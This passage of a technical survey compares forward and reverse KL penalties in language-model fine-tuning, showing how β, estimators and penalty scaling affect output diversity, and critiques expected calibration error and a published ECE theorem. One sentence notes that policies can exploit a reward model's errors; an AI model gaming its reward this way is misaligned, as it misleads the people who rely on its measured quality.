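For forward KL, the result follows from the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derived, π*(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)). Let Δ be the reward gap between the best answer and the next best, and p₁ the best answer's probability under the reference. Since Λ is larger than the highest reward, the denominator for every other answer is larger than Δ. The other answers therefore have a total probability below β(1 − p₁)/Δ, which shrinks to zero as β does.

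If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the better one reaches 99 per cent when Δ/β is 4.6 under reverse KL and 49.5 under forward KL. For 99.9 per cent, the figures are 6.9 and 499.5. Forward KL therefore resists concentration more strongly at a given β, but a developer can get the same resistance from reverse KL by using a larger β.

The theorem does not cover cases where several strategies tie for the best reward, since their lead is then zero. It also assumes that each strategy's effective reward stays fixed over a short stretch of training. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training under GRPO, under two of its variants, and under GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. The same pattern appeared in Qwen and Phi models. These runs show that a divergence penalty does not guarantee stable training, but they do not compare the divergences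 at equal reward.

### When the policy cannot reach the optimum

Everything so far assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. Dymetman argues that language models often cannot represent the ideal target, and that the direction of KL matters when they can't. With a pass-or-fail reward, that target is the filtered model, which is also the target in α-DPG.

One of his examples has five possible answers, of which the first three are correct and have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One policy is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the three in their original proportions. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on the third answer. Suppose a network can represent these two policies but not the ideal one. Under reward with a reverse-KL penalty, the more varied policy scores higher when β is above about 0.064. Below that,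 the narrower one scores higher, because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for its extra divergence.

Dymetman tests the argument on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35 per cent of the time. The policy chooses its last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot copy the first token directly. He maximises the reward with a reverse-KL penalty and computes every quantity exactly.

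| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The ideal target has an entropy of about 2.0. Dymetman also fitted the same kind of policy to that target by minimising forward KL, and this policy stayed much closer to the target by several measures. He concludes that the penalised objective causes a collapse that this kind of policy could avoid.

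The policies are not compared at equal reward. The forward-KL policy gives a correct sequence only 39 per cent of the time, barely more than the reference model, while the policies in the lower rows are almost always correct. Part of the narrowing is also an unavoidable result of accuracy. In a policy that never makes a mistake, each middle token can follow only one first token, because the middle token alone has to determine the last one. The policy can therefore produce at most three different sequences, whichever divergence was used to train it.

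The objective also doesn't explain the final step from three sequences to one. A policy that produces only 000, 111 and 222, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, has the same reward as a policy that always writes 000. Its reverse KL is smaller, so it scores better at every β, but gradient ascent evidently failed to find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure with a policy that could represent the ideal target. Training from the reference model with a small β still led to collapse, but starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

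His reply therefore leaves open how the two directions compare at equal accuracy in a restricted network. The evidence from larger models doesn't settle this either, because α-DPG gave better coverage but lower precision near forward KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues changed the training data together with the direction of KL. The experiment does show that two runs with the same final β can reach different policies if one of them lowered β gradually.

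### A stronger penalty does not always add variety

Larger values of β don't always restore diversity, so an experimenter can't rely on adjusting β alone to match policies. When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL coefficient in their RLHF experiments, per-prompt diversity fell.

This cannot continue indefinitely, because the optimum approaches the much more varied SFT model as β grows without limit. Over a limited range, however, raising β can increase or reduce diversity. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent. With rewards of 0 and 1, a reverse-KL penalty splits the probability evenly at a β of about 0.46. A stronger penalty shifts probability towards the bad answer and a weaker one shifts it towards the good answer, so both reduce entropy. Incomplete training could also explain the result. Under either explanation, the effect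 of β on diversity needs to be measured.

### Which penalty the program applies

A penalty's name may not match the divergence being optimized. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) examines how training programs estimate KL from sampled tokens. If a program puts one of these estimates directly into the loss, the estimate's average value and its gradient can correspond to different divergences.

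| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | Reverse KL | Zero |
| k2 | (log w)²/2 | Not exactly either KL | Reverse KL |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | Reverse KL | Forward KL |

GRPO usually estimates its KL penalty with k3 in the loss. A graph of the penalty would show reverse KL while training followed the gradient of forward KL, so an experiment that compares "GRPO with reverse KL" against a forward-KL method may be comparing forward KL with itself. If the loss used k1 instead, changing β would alter only the noise in the gradient. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward, as RLHF usually does, avoids both problems.

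Zhang and Ba also distinguish penalties on whole sequences from penalties on tokens. A sequence-level penalty charges each token for its own divergence and that of every later token, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token over a 1,000-token answer, the first token's training signal includes a penalty of about 10β at the sequence level and 0.01β at the token level. The same β then has very different effects, even if both programs use reverse KL.

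Some papers also define β the other way round. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) multiply the KL by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. They trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, and found that models trained with a weaker penalty were harder to steer towards the other side. Longer training had a similar effect. The number of training steps therefore also affects how far a policy moves, and two runs with the same β but different amounts of training are not equally strong. Dierking and colleagues caution that their settings do not provide a common scale for comparing training methods.

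### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair experiment tests a range of β values for each divergence and plots diversity against reward. No fixed factor converts one divergence's β into another's, so the ranges have to differ, and they should be wide enough for the rewards to overlap. The graph should also include the reference model, which every curve approaches when the penalty becomes very strong. If the forward-KL curve lies above the reverse-KL curve at the same reward, switching to forward KL added diversity that changing β could not. If the points fall on one curve, the original difference came from the strength of the penalty.

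Matching policies on KL from the reference would favour reverse KL, because its optimum earns, by construction, the highest reward possible at any given reverse KL. Matching on the training reward is also flawed, because a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. In the MARA experiment, policies with nearly equal training rewards scored 1.45 and 1.60 on a second reward model. It is better to match on an independent judgement of quality.

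Temperature needs the same treatment because it also trades quality for diversity. An experimenter can sample every trained policy at several temperatures and, for each divergence, record the highest diversity at each level of quality. The diversity score should also account for answer length.

When many prompts share one β, two policies can have the same average reward but different rewards on individual prompts, as in the example with an easier and a harder prompt. Grouping prompts by the reference model's success rate and comparing policies within each group reduces this problem. With pass-or-fail rewards, measuring diversity among correct answers alone is especially useful, because theory predicts that the choice of divergence won't affect it if the policy is flexible and fully trained.

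Uncertainty comes from both the prompts and the training runs, and each source needs its own estimate. For the prompts, the experimenter can draw a new set of the same size from the test prompts, with replacement, and recompute the difference between two policies. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95 per cent of the differences gives an interval. Each prompt has to keep all its answers from both policies, because resampling individual answers would duplicate some of them and make the answers look less varied than they are.

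Such an interval treats the trained policies as fixed, so it cannot show whether another run would give the same ranking. Checking that requires repeating the training with different random seeds. With three runs per divergence, all the runs of one would outscore all the runs of the other by chance 10 per cent of the time, counting either direction. With four runs each, this would happen just under 3 per cent of the time. Comparing six divergences at five values of β with four seeds would take 120 training runs. Testing only forward and reverse KL would take 40, so it may be a better use of the same compute.

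## What does expected calibration error measure in a language model?

Some comparisons of divergences report calibration as well as diversity. For f-DPO, Wang and colleagues presented their own version of expected calibration error (ECE) and a theorem about it. A model is perfectly calibrated if exactly 70 per cent of the answers it gives a 70 per cent probability are correct, and the same holds for every other probability. Such a model can still make many mistakes, as long as its probabilities are correspondingly low.

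### Calculating ECE

Let c be the model's confidence in an answer, and let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The exact ECE is

ECE = E[ |P(z = 1 | c) − c| ],

the average gap between a level of confidence and the share of answers at that level that are correct. Calculating it requires many answers with exactly the same confidence, and a model may never give the same value twice. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use an estimator from Naeini and colleagues (2015),

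ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where bin b contains n_b of the n answers, acc_b is the share of them that are correct and conf_b is their average confidence. The table shows the calculation for 100 answers, none of which has a confidence below 0.2.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
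| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.12. The model is underconfident in the lower two bins and overconfident in the upper two. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, but a reliability diagram shows it by plotting accuracy against confidence. Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.20 and depends on only ten answers.

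### Sources of confidence

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, and there are several ways to turn these into confidence in an answer. Confidence is easy to define for an image classifier because it gives each label a probability.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as its confidence. Researchers usually divide this probability by the total for all the option letters, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. The division matters when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that with one prompt, base models put an average of 24 per cent of their probability on the four letters, while instruction-tuned models put 99 per cent there. If a base model gives B a probability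 of 18 per cent and the other three letters 6 per cent in total, the division raises its confidence in B from 18 to 75 per cent.

For a free-form answer, the probability of the whole text is the product of its token probabilities, which falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token answer 0.12. The probability is also split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean instead,

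c = exp[(1/m) Σ log pᵢ],

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of m tokens. This removes the systematic effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two answers of two tokens each, and the second token is certain once the first is fixed. Each answer has a geometric mean of √0.5, or 0.71, so the two confidences add up to more than 1.

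Measuring confidence by agreement among samples avoids the problem of wording. The experimenter samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Small samples inflate this figure, because one group is usually larger by chance. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group in a sample of ten contains 6.2 answers on average, so the model appears 62 per cent confident.

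A model can also state its confidence as a number or in words, which *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) calls verbalized probability. A related method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

Other tests supply two candidate answers. One approach calculates the model's confidence in each candidate by dividing its probability by the sum of the two. If a model gives the two texts probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, the first gets a confidence of 0.99, although the model would almost never write either. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model rate each candidate separately, so both can get 0.9. Both methods test how a model judges answers it might never write.

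### Different scores for the same model

ECE depends heavily on which of these sources the researchers choose. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports the following ECEs for one model, GPT-4o, on three fact-checking datasets. The consistency score depends on whether the model's judgements agree when it works from different assumptions.

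| Dataset | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.371 | 0.368 | 0.300 |
| FeLMWk | 0.196 | 0.220 | 0.174 |
| HoVER | 0.400 | 0.407 | 0.273 |

Consistency has the lowest ECE on all three datasets. Stated confidence has a lower ECE than token probabilities on two of them and a slightly higher one on the third.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated the effect of how confidence is measured by keeping each answer and its correctness label fixed. They tested five open models on each of four question sets. Each model gave an answer and a stated probability. They then calculated the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, once with only the question before it and once with the full prompt that had produced it. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong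 one, so 0.5 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but their errors are mostly in opposite directions. Average token confidence was 0.15 after the question alone, which was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 0.73 after the full prompt, which was too high in all 20. In eight combinations, changing the prompt also changed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE.

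ECE also requires a rule for deciding which answers are correct. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match in 15 of the combinations, average accuracy fell from 49 to 39 per cent. The stricter rule changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.18 with the question alone, but by less than 0.01 with the full prompt.

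Methods for measuring a model's confidence don't have standard names. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), "token probability" refers to the probabilities of the digits in the model's stated confidence, rather than of the tokens in its answer. "Self-consistency" is the average stated confidence across the largest group of matching answers. If that group contains five of ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.9, this method gives 0.9, whereas the usual method gives 0.5, the share of answers that agree.

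Agreement among samples is the best-supported source of confidence for long answers. Müller and colleagues compared four sources on the same answers to science and mathematics questions, and these answers often ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Agreement among ten answers tracked accuracy well, but stated confidence, the probability of "True" and a product of token-level scores did not. However, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that agreement was reliably calibrated in base models that answered in a word or a sentence, but not in those that reasoned step by step first. The style of answer can therefore change calibration even when the model and the source of confidence stay the same.

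### Bins and sample size

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. If all 100 answers in the first table went into one bin, their average confidence would be 0.72 and their accuracy 0.66. ECE would fall from 0.12 to 0.06, because the underconfident answers would offset some of the overconfident ones. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) notes that any binning scheme underestimates the calibration error.

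That describes the effect of binning with unlimited data. In a small sample, chance raises the estimate, because ECE adds the sizes of the gaps and random errors in opposite directions do not cancel. Suppose a bin contains ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.7 and a 70 per cent chance of being correct. The share correct will differ from 0.7 by an average of 0.11, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 0.01. More bins leave fewer answers in each, so finer binning reduces the first problem but increases this upward bias.

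An experimenter can estimate the second effect by simulation. A program marks each answer as correct with a probability equal to its confidence, then recalculates ECE. The average over many repetitions is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. If two policies have ECEs close to this value, the test cannot show that either is miscalibrated.

### A tiny change with a large effect

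Exact ECE can be 0 even when a model gives correct and incorrect answers the same probability, and more data does not fix this. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and each can be answered "yes" or "no". The correct answer is "yes" for the first prompt and "no" for the second. A model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 on both prompts, and the experimenter samples its answers. Every sampled answer has a confidence of 0.5 and half are correct, so ECE is 0.

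Now suppose the model assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.51 on both prompts. About 51 per cent of the sampled answers are wrong and have a confidence of 0.51, while the other 49 per cent are correct and have a confidence of 0.49. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.51 in both groups, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.51. A single bin from 0.4 to 0.6 would combine the groups. Its average confidence would be 0.5002 and its accuracy 0.49, giving an ECE of about 0.01.

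| Probability of the correct answer | Exact ECE | ECE with 10 equal bins | ECE with 15 equal bins | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.260 | 0.713 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

With 10 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups, but with 15 bins both groups fall in the middle bin. The last row shows that slightly improving the model also raises exact ECE, to 0.49. The Brier score and log loss barely change in either case.

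*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that ECE is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the predictions can change ECE greatly. It proposes measuring how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the two-prompt example, this distance is 0.01, because moving every probability to 0.5 would be enough.

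Błasiok and colleagues prove that exact ECE is never smaller than a model's distance from perfect calibration. A low exact ECE therefore guarantees that the model is close to calibrated, but a high one does not show that it is far from calibrated. Binned ECE lacks this guarantee unless the experimenter shifts the bin boundaries randomly and adds the average bin width to the result, as they recommend.

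The choice of estimator matters more when the differences under study are small. Kim and Kang replaced ten-bin ECE with three other estimators, which changed the difference between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027 on average. Changing the prompt shifted it by 0.287. But Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. Such a reversal is most likely when the models have similar scores, and policies that differ only in their fine-tuning divergence may well have similar scores.

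### Alternatives to ECE

A model can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. If it is right 66 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.66, its ECE is 0, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check. Müller and colleagues warn that a similar problem can occur in practice. Many of the instruction-tuned models they tested put nearly all the probability on a single option letter, so each model's confidence was almost the same for every question. If that confidence is close to the model's accuracy, ECE will be low.

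The Brier score and log loss take this into account. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)². Log loss is the average of −log c for correct answers and −log(1 − c) for wrong ones. Both are proper scores, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving its true probability of being correct.

The next table shows these scores for the 100 answers from the first table, with each answer given its bin's average confidence. The second row instead uses the overall accuracy as every answer's confidence, and the third uses the accuracy of each answer's bin.

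| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.227 | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Always 0.66 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of each bin | 0 | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.64 |

ECE cannot distinguish the last two rows, although only the third contains useful information about individual answers. The Brier score and log loss favour the third row, but they also rate the uninformative constant slightly above the original confidences. This is because both scores combine calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. For the Brier score, the two parts are

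Brier score = Σ (n_b/n)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ (n_b/n)(acc_b − a)² + a(1 − a),

where a is the overall accuracy and, as here, all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. For the original confidences, this is 0.0165 − 0.0139 + 0.2244. The penalty for miscalibration is slightly larger than the credit for separating good answers from bad, so the constant comes out ahead.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the total before averaging, compared with 1.0 for the Brier score. If a model states a confidence of 1 and is wrong, its log loss is infinite. Researchers who apply log loss to stated confidence must therefore cap the confidence below 1, and the result depends on the cap.

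Smooth calibration error measures calibration alone, like ECE, but without the sudden jumps. It is the largest possible average of

w(c) · (z − c),

where the weight w(c) can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 but cannot change by more than the change in c. Exact ECE is what results without that last restriction, since the weight can then switch sign between 0.49 and 0.51 and count both gaps in full. In the two-prompt example, smooth calibration error is about 0.015. Nakkiran and colleagues use a related score, SmoothECE, which averages over nearby levels of confidence instead of dividing them into bins. Neither score solves the problem of the uninformative constant, so researchers still need a measure such as AUROC or the Brier score as well.

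### The effect of accuracy

A model's ECE can improve simply because the model answers more questions correctly. If a model always gives a confidence of 0.95, its ECE is 0.35 when its accuracy is 60 per cent and 0.15 when its accuracy is 80 per cent. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. This affects any ECE comparison between fine-tuned policies that differ in accuracy.

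Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting one model's answers so that its accuracy matches the other's. In the example, reweighting the more accurate model's answers to lower its accuracy to 60 per cent gives both models an ECE of 0.35. After such adjustments, the model that had seemed better calibrated often seemed worse.

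These adjustments can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.8, its ECE is 0. If its answers are reweighted to give an accuracy of 60 per cent, its ECE rises to 0.2. The adjusted score can show whether two models assign different confidence to their right and wrong answers. The ordinary score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to take a model's probabilities at face value.

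### Calibration and diversity

A model may vary its answers because it is unsure which one is right or because many answers are acceptable. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" in 70 per cent of samples and "Sydney" in 30 per cent. The question has one right answer, so the variety reflects uncertainty. If the model gave the same mix of answers when asked to name any Australian city, every answer would be correct.

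Agreement among samples can't distinguish the two cases. For the second request, the most common answer has a confidence of 0.7 and is certain to be correct, which adds a gap of 0.3 to ECE. A policy that named a wider range of cities would have a larger gap, although its answers would also be correct. Müller and colleagues similarly note that varied answers to an ambiguous question need not mean that a model is miscalibrated. Calibration tests therefore work best on questions with a single correct answer, whereas diversity tests often use stories and other tasks with many good answers.

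Even on questions with one correct answer, diversity does not determine calibration. In the next table, each model splits its answers in the same proportions on every question, and its confidence is the share of its most common answer in a large sample.

| Model | Split of answers | Most common answer correct | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% and 30% | 70% | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| B | 70% and 30% | 50% | 0.88 bits | 0.20 |
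| C | 100% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |

Models A and B are equally varied, but only A is calibrated. Model C is also calibrated, although its answers don't vary at all. If model A phrased its answers in many different ways, its self-BLEU would fall but its ECE would stay the same. When ECE is computed from stated confidence, it can change even if the answers stay exactly the same, for example if a model starts saying 0.9 instead of 0.7.

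Sampling temperature can change both output diversity and calibration. At a temperature of 0.5, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent becomes 84 and 16 per cent. If Model A chooses its answers this way, its entropy falls to 0.62 bits and its ECE rises to 0.14, although its most common answer is still correct 70 per cent of the time. For an overconfident model, a higher temperature can improve calibration and increase diversity. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting a single temperature after training was often the most effective way to calibrate a classifier. Two policies may therefore differ in ECE only because they need different temperatures. Müller and colleagues caution that adjusting the temperature cannot restore information that the confidence no longer contains, as when a model gives nearly the same confidence to every answer.

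## Does the choice of divergence change calibration?

Wang and colleagues studied calibration because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had reported that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that RLHF made its calibration worse. A general loss of ability is an unlikely cause, since the model averaged 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. Some individual scores changed more, however. RLHF raised the score on the LSAT, an American law-school admission test, from 67.0 to 72.0 per cent and lowered the score on SAT mathematics from 91.4 to 86.2 per cent.

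Later studies found the same problem in other models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports poor calibration after preference training across models and alignment methods. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, while its post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

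Comparing a model before and after post-training cannot isolate the effect of the divergence, because post-training also changes the data, the reward and the style of the answers. Showing that reverse KL causes the overconfidence requires comparing policies whose training differs only in the divergence.

### A theorem about ECE

Wang and colleagues' theorem relates the difference in ECE between two policies to the divergence between them. For KL it reads

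ECE(π₁) − ECE(π₂) ≤ 2 · E[√(2 · KL(π₁‖π₂))],

where the expectation runs over prompts. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence the limit is 4 · E[√(2 · JS)], with JS on the usual, halved scale. The confidence is the probability of an answer sampled from the policy, whereas Guo and colleagues use the most probable answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that if the reference model is well calibrated, a policy that stays close to it will be well calibrated too.

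The proof begins by replacing ECE with a different quantity,

E[Σ π(y) · |P(y) − π(y)|],

where P(y) is the true probability that y is the correct answer to the prompt. It then shows that this quantity differs between two policies by at most four times their total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, which limits that distance to √(KL/2), gives the final bound. These later steps are valid, but the replacement is not.

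ECE pools answers with the same confidence from all prompts, so errors on different prompts can cancel. The replacement takes the absolute gap separately for each prompt and answer, which prevents this cancellation. The proof justifies the replacement by the tower rule, under which an average equals the average of its conditional averages, but that rule does not allow the conditioning to move inside an absolute value.

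Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, each time giving one answer a probability of 0.7, and that answer is correct on seven of them. The model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0, but the proof's quantity is 0.42. When a question has two possible answers and only one is correct, this quantity always equals the probability of sampling the wrong answer, so it measures accuracy rather than calibration.

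The two-prompt example above contradicts the theorem itself. If one policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the other gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.51, the KL between them is about 0.0002 nats, and the theorem limits the change in ECE to 0.04. But ECE rises from 0 to 0.51. The quantity in the proof rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, which is within the limit. This objection is not from a published critique, but readers can check it against the proof in the September 2023 preprint. The conference version's abstract still claims that divergence constraints directly influence ECE.

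A similar theorem does hold for smooth calibration error. If the total variation distance between two policies on a prompt is δ, we can sample from them jointly so that their answers match with probability 1 − δ. When the answers match, their confidences differ by at most δ, which changes the weighted error w(c) · (z − c) by at most 2δ. When the answers differ, the weighted error changes by at most 2. The average change is therefore at most 4δ, and Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit as before.

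Even this version guarantees little in practice, because calibration error can never exceed 1 and the limit reaches 1 when the KL is only 0.125 nats on every prompt. If the log-ratio between the policies averages 0.01 per token, the KL reaches that level after 13 tokens. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one direction of KL, because total variation distance is the same in both directions and Pinsker's inequality applies to either.

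### The preference-pair experiment

Wang and colleagues also measured ECE while training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH with each of the six divergences, at β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. They treated each test pair as a two-way choice and calculated the model's confidence from its scores for the preferred and rejected replies. ECE rose during training, but it rose less with a larger β. They draw no conclusion about which divergence gives the best calibration.

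The formulas for the optimal policy predict the effect of β. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two replies, and 73 per cent of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The table gives the first reply's probability under the optimal policy.

| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
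| Reverse KL | 99.995% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 99.998% | 98.8% | 86.8% |
| α = 0.5 | 98.5% | 91.4% | 73.7% |
| Forward KL | 95.2% | 87.2% | 72.3% |

A calibrated policy would give 73 per cent. All four policies are overconfident at the two smaller values of β, and forward KL is the least overconfident. But as in the earlier example with these rewards, reverse KL with β at about 0.33 matches forward KL at 0.1, so much of the difference comes from penalty strength. With β at 0.9, every penalty except Jensen–Shannon comes within about two points of 73 per cent.

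This test has little bearing on factual confidence. A reply counts as correct if a person preferred it, and people may prefer a reply for its tone or level of detail. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also cites a disagreement rate of 37 per cent between raters on this dataset. A model could predict these preferences with perfect calibration and still be badly overconfident about history or medicine.

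The result may also depend on how the scores were normalised, which the paper does not fully specify. If two 100-token replies differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, their total probabilities imply 99.995 per cent confidence in the more probable one, while the per-token averages imply 52.5 per cent. The same policy could therefore look overconfident with one method and underconfident with the other.

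Differences in accuracy also make the divergences harder to rank. If every prediction had a confidence of 0.9, the accuracies from the main experiment would give an ECE of 0.36 for forward KL and 0.23 for reverse KL. The accuracies in the calibration test may differ, because preference accuracy compares each policy with its reference model.

The experiment also omits PPO. Wang and colleagues found that f-DPO reached a similar reward with less divergence than PPO, and they present better calibration as a benefit of that lower divergence. Testing that claim would require comparing the two methods' calibration directly.

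### Calibration after distillation

One result favours reverse KL. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) distilled a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher into a 7-billion-parameter student by minimising reverse KL on text that comes mostly from the student. The paper compared this method with two that approximately minimise forward KL. In ordinary knowledge distillation (KD), the student learns the teacher's next-token probabilities on human-written answers. In sequence-level distillation (SeqKD), it learns from texts the teacher wrote.

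The researchers tested calibration on SST2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They used the probabilities of the label words as confidence scores.

| Model | Accuracy on SST2 | Accuracy on BoolQ | ECE on SST2 | ECE on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.0% | 74.5% | 0.025 | 0.356 |
| MiniLLM | 89.7% | 67.8% | 0.099 | 0.502 |
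| KD | 84.7% | 63.5% | 0.191 | 0.682 |
| SeqKD | 66.5% | 62.8% | 0.243 | 0.681 |

MiniLLM has the lowest ECE of the three students on both tests. Gu and colleagues suspect that forward KL leads a student to give high probability to text that is very improbable under the teacher, whereas reverse KL leads it to focus on the main parts of the teacher's distribution.

MiniLLM is also the most accurate student, which could explain much of its advantage. If all four models gave every SST2 answer a confidence of 0.95, their ECEs would be 0.02 for the teacher, 0.05 for MiniLLM, 0.10 for KD and 0.29 for SeqKD. The order would match the reported one even though the models were equally confident.

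The BoolQ figures are hard to interpret because overconfidence alone cannot explain them. At KD's accuracy, a model that was always 100 per cent confident would have an ECE of 0.365, but the reported value is 0.682. All four models exceed the ECE that constant full confidence would produce at their accuracy. They must have given some correct answers with low confidence, perhaps because they assigned much of their probability to words other than the labels. If so, the test partly measures how well each student learned the expected answer format.

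The training methods differ in more than the direction of KL. MiniLLM also trains on its own text, mixes some of the teacher's next-token probabilities into sampling, and continues training on general pretraining data. A fairer comparison would change only the direction, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they trained students with forward or reverse KL on the students' own texts. The result still suggests that policy-gradient training doesn't necessarily ruin calibration, since MiniLLM uses it and its calibration was closer to the teacher's than the other students' was.

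*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the reverse-KL objective can remain low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on tokens other than the target. This could affect calibration, because a student might copy the teacher's confidence in its main answer but give the wrong probabilities to the alternatives. ECE for the main answer would miss this error, but a score that covers the full set of options would detect it.

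### Separating entropy from the pull of the reference model

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of both diversity and calibration to the KL penalty. If a share p of people prefer one of two answers, they show that the optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty gives that answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · p^(1/β).

If the reference model is neutral and β is 0.1, an answer that 80 per cent of people prefer gets a probability of 99.9999 per cent. If β is 1, it gets exactly 80 per cent. The overconfidence in this example therefore comes from the small β, and a reverse-KL penalty of the right strength would remove it.

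A large β also ties the policy closely to the reference model, which a developer may not want. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), separates the two parts of the KL penalty. It maximises

expected reward + η · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) log π_ref(y),

where η sets the strength of the entropy bonus and β the pull towards answers that the reference model finds probable. (The paper writes α for η, but it has no connection with alpha-divergences.) When η equals β, the last two terms are the ordinary reverse-KL penalty.

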